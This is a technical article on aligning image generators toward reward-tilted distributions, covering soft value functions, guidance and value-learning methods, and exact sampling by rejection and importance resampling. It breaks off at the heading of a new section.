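# Reward-Tilted Target Distributions in the Alignment of Image Generators

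## What is a reward-tilted distribution, and why aim for it?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt and a set of random numbers into a picture. The same prompt gives different pictures with different random numbers, so the generator has a probability distribution over images for each prompt, called the base distribution, p. Pretraining on a large collection of captioned pictures determines this distribution, and a fair part of its probability lies on images that people don't want. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists miscounted objects, duplicated limbs and unappealing styles among the common faults. Aligning an image generator mostly means moving probability from such images to those that people prefer.

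A reward-tilted distribution is an exact statement of where the probability should go. Multiply the base probability of each image x by the exponential of a reward r(x), which is a number that grades the image, and rescale so that the total is one:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

The normalizing constant Z is the average of exp(r(x)/α) over images from the base model. A lower temperature α gives a stronger tilt. Some authors write λ = 1/α instead and call λ the reward strength. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents p* as the common target of methods that steer a frozen generator while it runs. The same distribution is the optimum of the usual objective for fine-tuning a generator by reinforcement learning, so in theory the two kinds of methods share a target, even though their implementations have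 little in common.

### From noise to an image

Nearly all of these methods work on diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. A diffusion model starts from a process that destroys images. Take a clean image x_0 (in practice often a compressed code that a decoder later turns into pixels), add a little Gaussian noise, and go on adding until time T, when almost nothing but noise x_T remains. At a time t in between, the noisy image is

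x_t = c_t x_0 + σ_t ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, c_t sets how much of the image survives and σ_t how much noise has come in.

Generation runs this process backwards, and the only trained part it needs is a denoiser, a neural network that takes the noisy image, the time and the prompt and predicts the clean image. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, and the best prediction by that measure is the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. This average is called the posterior-mean estimate or Tweedie estimate, and is usually written x̂_0(x_t) = E[x_0 | x_t]. Under heavy noise it is blurry, because it averages very different images.

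From the denoiser one gets the score. In this field the word means the gradient ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t, and it has nothing to do with the marks a reward model gives. The score points in the direction in which noisy images become more common, and it satisfies

∇log p_t(x) = (c_t x̂_0(x) − x) / σ_t²

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives the full proof, which is short. The distribution p_t is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on c_t x_0 for each clean image x_0. The log-gradient of each Gaussian is (c_t x_0 − x)/σ_t². The log-gradient of the mixture is the average of these terms, with the same weights that define the posterior mean. A perfect denoiser outputs that mean, so the score can be computed exactly from its output.

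There are two standard ways to use the score. Suppose that over a short time h the noising process moves the image by h f_t(x) and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation g_t √h. To go back from t to t − h, one sampler takes the deterministic step

x ← x − h f_t(x) + ½ h g_t² ∇log p_t(x)

and the other takes a random one,

x ← x − h f_t(x) + h g_t² ∇log p_t(x) + g_t √h z

with fresh Gaussian noise z each time. As h shrinks, the first rule becomes an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and the second a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Started from the same noise distribution, both yield noisy images with distribution p_t at every time t, and both end at p. One says that they share their marginals, the marginal being the distribution at a single time.

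The random and deterministic samplers have the same marginals, even though the random one keeps adding noise. The noise spreads the density out, which changes p_t at the rate ½ g_t² Δp_t, where Δ is the Laplacian. But the random sampler also has an extra score term, which pulls probability back towards dense regions and changes p_t at the rate −½ g_t² ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t). The two changes cancel because p_t ∇log p_t equals ∇p_t. The same argument works for any amount of noise, provided that the extra score term grows with it, so the two samplers belong to a family with the same marginals.

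The ODE and SDE produce the same distribution of images at each time, but their paths differ. Under the ODE, the final image is a fixed function of the starting noise x_T, and p is the distribution of that function's outputs on Gaussian noise (the pushforward of the noise). Under the SDE, one starting noise can lead to many images. Lu cautions against swapping one sampler for the other when the paths matter, as they do in several alignment methods. With an imperfect denoiser and a finite number of steps, even the distributions at each time agree only approximately.

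Flow models use a simpler bridge between image and noise, the straight line x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_T with T = 1. They train a network to predict the average velocity x_T − x_0 of the lines that pass through x_t. With Gaussian noise, this velocity equals (x_t − x̂_0(x_t))/t, so it carries the same information as x̂_0(x_t). *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) proves that flow models also have a family of SDEs with the same marginals as the ODE. Its image experiments use FLUX.1-dev, a flow model with 12 billion parameters, and take 28 steps per picture.

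### What an image reward measures

A reward can be any function of the image, such as how blue it is or whether a classifier finds a cat in it. The rewards that matter most for alignment are neural networks that predict human preference. ImageReward, from April 2023, set the pattern. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs in which one image beat the other. They then trained a network, on top of the vision-language model BLIP, so that differences in reward predict the winner:

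probability that a beats b = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

On test prompts, the preferred image received the higher reward in about 65% of pairs, which is about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

A month later, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web application that showed users two images for their own prompt and recorded which one they kept, then trained PickScore on over half a million of these choices. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that maps texts and images to vectors in one space, and the reward is the scaled inner product of the two vectors. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call this "superhuman", but the experts did not know what the users had in mind, so the word means that PickScore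 predicted a user's choice better than other people did.

The third well-known family is the Human Preference Score, or HPS. Its first two versions also fine-tuned CLIP. For the third version, *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) switched to a larger vision-language model and collected 1.17 million comparisons, adding high-quality real photographs to the images compared. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3 misranks images from newer generators, sometimes scoring off-topic or low-quality ones highly, and retrains it on 212,000 more comparisons of images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Each of these rewards is fitted to particular people's judgements of images from particular generators, and is least reliable on images unlike those.

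Training such a reward model determines only the differences in reward between images for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes no predicted preference, and it leaves p* unchanged because Z cancels it. The scale of the rewards does matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α, so α = 1 can be interpreted only when the reward model is specified. *HPSv3++* reports that, for groups of Qwen-Image pictures made from one prompt, the standard deviation of the original reward model's scores was 2.79, and after the first stage of retraining it was 5.63. At α = 1, the tilt would multiply a picture's probability relative to one scoring a standard deviation lower by about 16 under the original model and about 280 under the retrained one.

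If the reward fits the formula above perfectly, α = 1 does have a natural meaning. The factor exp(r(a) − r(b)) is then the odds that a person prefers image a to image b, and the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of a over b by those odds. If seven out of ten people prefer a, the tilt makes a 2.3 times as likely, relative to b, as it was under the base model.

### The tilted distribution as an optimum

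The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice. It follows from a compromise between two wishes, a high average reward and a small departure from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a candidate distribution q from p,

KL(q, p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q is the average over images drawn from q. It is never negative, it is zero only if q and p are the same, and it is infinite if q makes images that p never makes. The compromise is to choose q so as to maximise

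J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q, p)

The temperature is now the price of departure. To find the best q, put both terms under one average. Since r(x) = α log exp(r(x)/α),

J(q) = −α E_q[log( q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/α)) )]

By definition p(x) exp(r(x)/α) = Z p*(x). Substituting this and taking the constant out of the average gives

J(q) = α log Z − α KL(q, p*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is at most zero and reaches zero only when q = p*. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, and the best attainable value is α log Z. Lu's notes contain this proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula more mechanically, by setting the derivative of J to zero with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that q sums to one. The rearrangement above also shows that any sampler falls short of the best J by exactly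 α times its KL divergence from p*.

If the arguments of the divergence are reversed, so that the penalty is KL(p, q), the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that it becomes α p(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant that is larger than every reward and makes the total probability one.

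The same distribution can be derived from Bayes' rule, without a penalty. Suppose that a viewer approves of an image x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/α), and take p as the prior. The distribution of images given approval is then proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/α), which is p*, and the exponentiated reward serves as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this interpretation for language models, and the algebra is the same for images. In some cases the reward comes from an actual likelihood. If r(x) = log p(y | x), the log-probability that a classifier assigns label y to the image, then Uehara and colleagues note that α = 1 gives exactly the base model's distribution of images with label y. At α = 0.5 the likelihood is squared, as if the same evidence had been counted twice. For a preference model, the likelihood is closer to an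 analogy, because no experiment determines which α gives the evidence its correct weight.

The main reason for this compromise is that rewards are imperfect. If r measured exactly what every user wanted, there would be little reason to stay close to p. But preference models err most on images unlike those they were trained on, and an unrestrained search for high reward leads toward such images. Although the base model was not trained on preferences, it has learned from a great many images, and p*(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero. Staying close to p also keeps some of the base model's variety, which matters to users who ask for several images at once. And when annotators agree on only two pairs in three, a small lead in reward is a weak reason to rule out the other image entirely. This does not show that a sample from p* is what a user wants, and someone who needs a single image may prefer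 the best of many.

### Four kinds of image

To see what the tilt does, suppose that for the prompt "a lighthouse" a generator makes four kinds of picture: a photograph by day (probability 0.4), a photograph by night (0.3), a watercolour (0.2) and a woodcut (0.1). Their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the least likely kind has the highest reward. At α = 1 the four weights p(x) exp(r(x)) are 0.4, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009. They sum to Z = 4.702, and dividing by Z gives the row for α = 1 in the table below. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, an effective number of kinds that would be 4 if all four were equally likely and 1 if only one occurred.

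| Temperature α | Day photo | Night photo | Watercolour | Woodcut | Mean reward | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.302 | 0.290 | 0.249 | 0.160 | 1.27 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.964 | 2.96 | 1.2 |

Computing the objective J at α = 1 confirms the optimum. The base model has no penalty and scores 1.00. A generator that makes only woodcuts has a mean reward of 3 and a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.30, so it scores 0.70. The tilted distribution p* has a mean reward of 2.08 and a penalty of 0.54, and scores 1.55, which is log Z. With the reversed penalty and the same α, the optimum would be 0.126, 0.138, 0.170 and 0.566, which has more woodcuts and more day photographs than p* and fewer of the two kinds in between.

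The mild tilt in the second row raises both the mean reward and the variety. The reward favours the kinds of image that the base model produces less often, so a little tilting makes the kinds more equally likely, and only a strong tilt reduces variety. If the rewards had been reversed, with 3 for the day photograph, any amount of tilting would have reduced variety.

One identity accounts for all of these rows. Divide p*(a) by p*(b) for two images a and b. The constant Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

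log(p*(a)/p*(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/α

At a given temperature α, the relative odds of two images under the target depend only on their base odds and their reward gap. Woodcuts are a quarter as frequent as day photographs in the base distribution, but their reward is higher by 3. The two are therefore equally frequent under the target when 3/α = log 4, which gives a temperature of about 2.16, and woodcuts are more frequent at any lower temperature.

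GX-Chen and colleagues draw two consequences. When two images have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so the tilted distribution keeps the base model's proportions at every temperature. If watercolours and woodcuts had the same reward, watercolours would remain twice as common however low α was. When rewards differ even slightly, a low temperature turns the difference into an enormous ratio of probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues describe α = 0.001 as commonly used in reinforcement learning, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two outputs that are equally common under the base model more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Their experiments concern language models and models of molecules, but the identity is algebraic and also holds for images.

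As α goes to infinity, the reward term disappears and p* returns to p. As α goes to zero, p* becomes the base distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward, so any images that tie keep their base proportions. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward on real images, so this limit would normally be one image per prompt.

### Variety between modes and within them

The four kinds of lighthouse are modes, which are regions of high probability, each with one composition or style. Images within a mode also differ, since no two woodcuts from the generator are identical, so variety depends on both the spread of probability over the modes and the differences among images within each mode. If the base distribution is a mixture in which mode k has weight w_k and internal distribution p_k, then after tilting, the weight of mode k is proportional to w_k times the average of exp(r(x)/α)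 over p_k, and its internal distribution is proportional to p_k(x) exp(r(x)/α). A reward that is constant within each mode, as in the lighthouse example, can shift weight among the modes but does not change the distribution within any of them.

What happens inside a mode depends on the shape of the reward there. Take one Gaussian mode with mean μ and variance s², and a linear reward r(x) = kx. The exponent of the tilted density is −(x − μ)²/(2s²) + kx/α, and completing the square turns it into

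−(x − μ − s²k/α)² / (2s²) + constant

This is a Gaussian with mean μ + s²k/α and the same variance as before, s². At any temperature above zero, the tilt moves the whole mode towards higher reward without narrowing it.

A reward with a peak can narrow a mode as well as move it. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's analysis, the reward r(x) = −(x − m)², which peaks at m, changes a mode's variance from s² to s²/(1 + 2s²/α) under the exact tilt. With s² = α = 1, the mode moves two thirds of the way to m and keeps a third of its variance. In general, a reward that curves downwards across a mode narrows it, a linear one leaves its width unchanged, and one that curves upwards widens it.

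The harmless linear reward can still greatly reduce the variety between modes. For example, a distribution might have two equally likely Gaussian modes of variance 1 at −2 and +2. Tilting it with r(x) = x and α = 1 shifts each mode to the right by 1 and leaves its variance unchanged, but the right-hand mode becomes e⁴ ≈ 55 times as heavy as the other and holds 98% of the probability. A single measure of diversity would show a large loss here, without showing that the variety within each mode was intact.

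This makes "mode collapse" an awkward term. GX-Chen and colleagues use it for concentration in the target itself, which would lead even a perfect optimiser to produce nearly identical outputs at a low temperature. When comparing samplers, it helps to reserve the term for diversity lost beyond what the target prescribes, whether whole modes or variation within one. If the target puts 96% of its probability on woodcuts, a sampler can make 96% woodcuts without having collapsed, but it has collapsed if it makes the same woodcut every time.

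### What to ask of a method

We cannot sample directly from p* for a real image generator. Z is an average over every image the model might make, and the reward is defined on finished images, whereas a sampler has to choose a direction at each noisy step. To choose correctly, it needs the soft value function, which summarises the exponentiated reward expected from a given noisy image and is in general as hard to compute as the original problem. Every practical method therefore replaces some exact quantity with one that is feasible to compute, and the methods differ in which quantity they replace.

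For each method, we can therefore ask whether its images follow p* in some limit, and which resource must grow to reach that limit, such as the number of particles, the length of a chain, or the amount of training. A method with such a limit is asymptotically exact in that resource. The practical value of this property depends on how much of the resource an ordinary run can use. If a run stops well short of the limit, or no limit exists, it is useful to know whether the method samples from a tilt at the wrong temperature, a tilt with the wrong weights on the modes, or a distribution of another form. To judge the method's effect on diversity, both between modes and within them, we should compare its samples with p* at the same temperature rather than with the base model, which may be more varied than p* or, as with the lighthouses at α = 4, less varied.

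## What must a sampler know at each denoising step?

A diffusion sampler settles much of a picture while it is still mostly noise, so it needs a forecast of the rewards within reach of a noisy image x_t. For the tilted target, the right forecast is the soft value function,

V_t(x_t) = α log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

The average is over the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability under the base model given x_t. When no noise is left, only one clean image is possible, so V_0 = r. When x_T is almost pure noise, it contains almost no information about x_0, so the average covers all the images the base model can generate, and V_T is nearly the constant α log Z.

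That constant was the best attainable value of the objective J. The same proof shows that, for a single noisy image x_t, V_t(x_t) is the highest value of mean reward minus α times the KL penalty that any way of finishing x_t can achieve.

Suppose the clean image behind x_t is equally likely to have reward 0 or 2. The average reward is 1 at every temperature α. The soft value V_t is log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43 at α = 1, and 0.25 log((1 + e⁸)/2) ≈ 1.83 at α = 0.25. It exceeds the average because a steered sampler can reach the better images more than half the time. At α = 1, the best trade-off is to reach them 88% of the time, which gives a mean reward of 1.76 and a penalty of 0.33. At lower temperatures, the same steering incurs a smaller penalty, and V_t approaches 2.

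Ranking noisy images by soft value, α log E[exp(r/α)], can give a different order from ranking them by average reward. Suppose that, under the base model, one noisy image is equally likely to end with reward 0 or 2, while every possible ending of another has reward 1.2. The second has the higher average reward, but the first has the higher soft value at both α = 1 and α = 0.25. Relative to the base model, the target therefore favours the first image over the second by factors of about 1.26 and 12, respectively.

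### How the value steers the sampler

Add noise to images from p* in the usual way, and let p_t* be their distribution at time t. Bayes' rule says that p(x_0) p(x_t | x_0) = p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t), so

p_t*(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α) p(x_t | x_0) dx_0 = p_t(x_t) exp(V_t(x_t)/α) / Z

The noisy marginals of the target are therefore the base marginals with a tilt of their own, in which V_t takes the place of the reward. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the score that a sampler of p* needs:

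∇log p_t*(x) = ∇log p_t(x) + (1/α) ∇V_t(x)

With this score in place of the base score, the deterministic and the random sampler both end at p*, up to the usual errors of a finite number of steps. The correction also has a concrete meaning for the denoiser. Since the score is a rescaled posterior mean,

(1/α) ∇V_t(x_t) = (c_t/σ_t²) (E*[x_0 | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t])

where E* averages over the same clean images after weighting each by exp(r(x_0)/α). The gradient points from the average ending towards the average good ending.

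A sampler that moves in discrete random steps can use V_t without its gradient. Noising works identically for p and p*, so applying Bayes' rule to a single step gives

p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp((V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V_t(x_t))/α)

The best step is thus the base model's step, reweighted towards states whose value has risen. These probabilities must sum to one, which gives the soft Bellman recursion,

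V_t(x_t) = α log E[exp(V_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) | x_t], with V_0 = r

The value at each step is computed from the values one step later, starting from the finished image and working backward. For a short step, the reweighting and the score correction agree, because the base transition is a narrow Gaussian. V_{t−1} is nearly linear across it, so the reweighting only shifts its mean.

Probabilists call this construction Doob's h-transform, with h = exp(V_t/α). Under the base sampler, the expected value of h at the next step equals its current value, which is the Bellman recursion again. In continuous time, the transform adds (g_t²/α) ∇V_t to the drift of the SDE. Uehara and colleagues note that computational statisticians call the soft value a twisting potential, and some recent work on images calls V_t/α the "expected future reward".

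The reweighted step is correct only if the base transitions reverse the noising process, including its randomness. Within a family of samplers that share the same marginals, the distribution of final images from a given x_t can differ, and the ODE produces only one image. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, therefore set the noise to the one level at which the sampler's final images follow p(x_0 | x_t). The corrected score, by contrast, works with any sampler in the family.

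### Two errors in the usual shortcut

A sampler needs an estimate of V_t to use any of this, and the most common one takes little extra computation. The denoiser already produces the posterior-mean estimate x̂_0(x_t), so the sampler can score it as though it were the finished image and use r(x̂_0(x_t)) for V_t(x_t). This is the simplest example of a plug-in estimate, which approximates the soft value by scoring one or a few guesses of the final image.

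In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) separate the shortcut into two replacements. The first replaces the logarithm of the mean exponentiated reward with the mean reward. The second replaces the average reward of the images with the reward of the average image. For example, suppose an image is a single number, the two equally likely endings are x = 0 and x = 2, and r(x) = x²/2, so the rewards are again 0 and 2. The average image is x = 1. At α = 1, the plug-in estimate is the reward of that image, 0.5, while the mean reward is 1 and the soft value is 1.43.

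The mean reward can never exceed the soft value. When rewards vary little compared with α, it falls short by about Var(r(x_0) | x_t)/(2α), so the shortfall grows as α drops. The average image's reward can overestimate or underestimate the soft value. With r(x) = √(2x), the two endings keep their rewards of 0 and 2, but the average image scores 1.41, which happens to be close to the soft value at α = 1. For real pictures, this score is also less reliable because preference models were trained on few images like the denoiser's blurry averages.

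Both errors shrink as the noise decreases and x_t determines the clean image more precisely. Jain and colleagues measured them in two-dimensional problems, where they could complete 1,000 denoising runs from each noisy state as a reference. The plug-in estimate and the reward of a single complete run both had high bias and variance, generally worse at higher noise. The single run's reward is biased however accurate the sampler is, because its average is the mean reward, which differs from the value being estimated.

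For methods that follow a gradient, Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, gives the error in closed form. The gradient of the mean reward is a covariance over the possible clean images,

∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = (c_t/σ_t²) Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t)

and the gradient of the plug-in estimate, with an exact denoiser, is the same covariance after a straight-line approximation at x̂_0 has replaced the reward. It is right about the mean reward if r is linear across all the plausible images. It misses any curvature, and this omission biases the final images of plug-in guidance.

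### Sampling the possible endings

The direct remedy is to draw N endings from p(x_0 | x_t) and compute

V_t(x_t) ≈ α log( (1/N) Σ exp(r(x_0^i)/α) )

This estimate converges to the soft value as N grows. For finite N it is too low on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. In the example with rewards 0 and 2 at α = 0.25, the estimate averages 1.41 with two endings and 1.71 with four, while the true value is 1.83. The estimate is worse when high rewards are rare. If only one ending in a hundred has reward 2 and the rest have 0, the soft value at that temperature is 0.86, but nine times in ten a batch of ten endings contains none with reward 2 and the estimate is 0.

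Drawing the endings takes most of the computation. A 28-step sampler that runs 16 endings to completion after every step makes about 6,000 denoiser calls, compared with 28 in an ordinary run. If the method also needs the gradient, it has to differentiate through all those runs.

Flow maps reduce this computation. A flow map is a network that jumps along the path of the ODE in one evaluation, from a noisy image straight to the end. It can't estimate the average over endings by itself, because it always gives the same ending for the same x_t. *GLASS Flows* (2025) supplied the missing randomness using a pretrained model, without new training. The method holds x_t fixed, starts a second image from fresh noise and denoises that one into a sample from p(x_0 | x_t). At each inner step, the two images are noisy views of the same clean image, and a suitable weighted average of them is another noisy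 view, with a signal-to-noise ratio c²/σ² equal to the sum of theirs. The pretrained denoiser can process that average directly. Each ending still takes several inner steps.

Potaptchik and colleagues train a flow map that compresses the inner process into a single jump, taking x_t and fresh noise and returning one ending. They estimate ∇V_t from these endings in two ways. The first differentiates the formula above through the map. The second uses only the rewards, comparing the reward-weighted average of the endings with the plain average. On ImageNet, their steered sampler, with one image in progress, beat the best of 1,000 unsteered images on several rewards at a fraction of the compute.

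Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Maps*, developed the same kind of map at about the same time, along with a version for existing flow maps. This version adds fresh noise to x_t, jumps to a clean image and repeats. These images do not follow p(x_0 | x_t), so the method weights each one, partly by how plausible x_t is as a noisy copy of it. With the full weights, the estimate of ∇V_t converges to the true value.

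In the full weights, the other terms grow with the number of dimensions and outweigh the reward, so in their large text-to-image experiments Holderrieth and colleagues weight by reward alone and rescale each part of the gradient to a common size. The convergence proof does not cover this version, but it works well on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions against the prompt. The small one-step model SANA-Sprint rose from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds per image, while picking the best of many independent images reached 0.79 in 15 seconds. A flow-map version of FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but the time per image went from 11 seconds to 483. In both cases the method returns the highest-scoring image generated along the way, so some of the gain comes from selection (the competing methods had the same advantage).

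### One pool of endings for every step

All these methods draw new endings for every noisy image. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, avoid this by turning the conditional average around with Bayes' rule:

exp(V_t(x_t)/α) = E_p[p(x_t | x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α)] / E_p[p(x_t | x_0)]

Both averages now run over ordinary images for the prompt, whatever x_t is. The method, LiDAR, makes a pool of such images in advance with a fast, rough sampler, scores them once, and uses them at every step. Each pool image has a weight w_i proportional to p(x_t | x_0^i), which is a simple Gaussian in the distance between them, and a second weight w_i* that also includes the factor exp(r/α). The correction to the score is then

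(c_t/σ_t²) Σ (w_i* − w_i) x_0^i

which attracts the sampler to high-reward pool images and repels it from poor ones, without differentiating any network.

With SDXL, four plain images took 42 seconds to generate and scored 0.545 on GenEval. DATE, a recent gradient-guidance method, took 272 seconds and scored 0.570. LiDAR took 98 seconds and scored 0.585 with 50 pool images, and took 79 seconds and scored 0.598 with 100 pool images from a one-step model.

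The accuracy of this estimate of V_t depends on the noise level. Under heavy noise, many pool images are plausible sources of x_t, so the averages are informative. Later in denoising, in a space of many thousands of dimensions, one pool image is usually so much nearer to x_t than the others that it gets all the weight with or without the reward, and the correction vanishes. The experiments set the reward strength λ to 5,000, so a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an image's weight by e⁵⁰. While the noise is heavy, the correction therefore pulls samples towards the highest-reward image in the pool. This is a very low-temperature target, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of diversity.

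### Learning the value

A network can also learn to predict V_t directly from noisy images. Uehara and colleagues describe two ways to train it. Monte Carlo regression fits a function f(x_t) to exp(r(x_0)/α) by least squares, and the best fit is exp(V_t/α). Soft Q-learning uses the Bellman recursion and fits each step to the network's own prediction one step later. The exponential makes both methods awkward when the temperature α is low. With rewards of 0 and 2 and α = 0.25, the regression targets are 1 and 2,981, so a few high-reward images dominate the fit.

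*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) avoids the exponential and most of the training. Its model, StitchVM, joins the early layers of a frozen diffusion model, which already handle noisy images, to the later layers of a reward model, which already encode human preferences. To choose where to join them, the method fits a linear map between many pairs of layers and picks the pair with the smallest error. It then fine-tunes the joint and the reward layers on unlabelled images. Each image gets a random amount of noise, and the network learns to predict the original reward model's score for the clean version. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a CLIP reward, this took about 10 GPU-hours at a resolution of 512 pixels.

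A stitched HPSv3 loses little accuracy under moderate noise. On image pairs from a standard preference dataset, the original identified the preferred image 85.5% of the time when the images were clean. The stitched version did so 84.5% of the time at noise level 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9, where the mixture is nine parts noise to one part image. In guidance with the HPSv2 reward, replacing the plug-in gradient cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and raised the reward slightly. In one reinforcement-learning method, scoring partly denoised images instead of finished ones cut training from 191.5 to 84.7 GPU-hours with the same final reward.

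However, the least-squares fit to plain rewards learns the mean reward instead of the soft value. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* acknowledges this and gives more stable training as the reason for the choice. StitchVM therefore removes the error of scoring an average image, but it still averages rewards without first exponentiating them, and the resulting error matters most at low temperatures.

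Kim found another weakness in StitchVM: it learns from dataset images without their prompts, while the generator draws from its own distribution for a particular prompt. This mismatch hardly matters under light noise, because x_t nearly determines the clean image, but under heavy noise the network's prediction moves towards the average reward of the dataset. VaLoP therefore evaluates the value network at a lower noise level s, where it is more reliable. It takes one deterministic step from x_t to level s, computes the gradient of the network's value there, and uses the derivative of the step to convert it into a gradient at x_t. With s = t this is ordinary guidance by the value network, and with s = 0 it is plug-in guidance. Intermediate values gave the best results, and Kim settled on s = 0.6t. A faster variant, VaLoP-Fast, trains a small network to predict the effect of converting the gradient.

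The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 as the reward.

| Guidance | HPSv2 | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.694 | not given |
| Plug-in gradient | 0.361 | 0.711 | 54.5 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 0.647 | 17.8 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.726 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 0.702 | 15.4 |

StitchVM guidance raised the reward but reduced prompt-following below that of the unguided model, while VaLoP improved both. Most of the gain comes from carrying the gradient back. In a separate run, using the gradient at the lower noise level without carrying it back scored only 0.365. These scores do not measure how close any method comes to p*. VaLoP also estimates the mean reward, and Kim tunes the guidance strength for each reward. A test on a two-dimensional mixture with a known value function gives better evidence of accuracy, and VaLoP's samples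 came closest to the target there.

### Which methods need the value

Gradient guidance needs ∇V_t and usually gets it from a plug-in estimate. Particle samplers need V_t itself to decide which partly denoised images to copy and which to drop, and they can carry weights that correct for errors in their estimates of V_t. Rejection sampling and searches over the initial noise don't need to estimate V_t or its gradient, because they score only finished images. The same is true of Markov chains that run on finished images or on starting noise, but a chain that runs at an intermediate noise level needs V_t or its gradient.

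Reinforcement learning and preference optimisation can also train a network using only finished images. If the network learned to sample from the tilted distribution this way, its weights would encode the correction (1/α) ∇V_t. Direct reward backpropagation differentiates a finished image's reward along the single path that produced it, without the average over possible final images that defines V_t.

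## Can the target be sampled exactly, and at what cost?

Rejection sampling draws exactly from p*, using only finished images and their rewards. Given an upper bound r_max on the reward, it generates an image x from the base model, keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/α), and otherwise discards it and tries again. The kept images therefore follow p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/α). The method keeps a fraction Z exp(−r_max/α) of the images. For the lighthouse prompt, this is 4.702/e³ ≈ 0.23 at α = 1 and about 0.10 at α = 0.25, so each kept image takes on average about four attempts at α = 1 and ten at α = 0.25.

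That case is easy because a tenth of the base images share the highest reward, and the kept fraction never falls below that share. With a learned reward on real images, almost no images share the highest reward, and the kept fraction keeps falling as α does. Preference networks also have no known maximum reward. If some rewards exceed the assumed r_max, the sampler always keeps those images, and the best of them appear less often than they should.

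Importance resampling needs no maximum. Draw N base images, give each the weight w_i = exp(r(x_i)/α), and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. With N = 1 this is the base model. As N grows, the distribution of the returned image converges to p*, so the method is asymptotically exact in N. (Returning the highest-reward image instead has no such limit at a fixed temperature.)

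The usual measure of how well a pool of images serves this purpose is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single image has all the weight. For a large pool, the effective sample size divided by N, or the useful fraction of the pool, approaches E[w]²/E[w²]. If r/α is Gaussian under the base model with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[w] = exp(m + s²/2) and E[w²] = exp(2m + 2s²), so the useful fraction is exp(−s²). This is 1.8% at s = 2 and 0.012% at s = 3, or about one image in 8,000. The original HPSv3 scores of Qwen-Image pictures had a standard deviation of 2.79 within a prompt. If they were Gaussian, α = 1 would leave one useful image in 2,400. The retrained reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.63, which would leave one in 60 trillion under the same assumptions.

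A small effective sample size also reduces variety, because repeated draws from one pool return the same few images. Generating a fresh pool for every output avoids the repeats but multiplies the computation by N.

In *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) used an aesthetic score to reweight 1,024 generated images for each class in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. At λ = 3.5, with the score in units of its standard deviation, the effective sample size averaged 18. The Gaussian formula with s = 3.5 would give far less than one. Part of the gap arises because scores vary less within a class than across classes. The effective sample size is also optimistic when the pool is small, because it doesn't account for high-reward images missing from the pool.

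### Rejection at every denoising step

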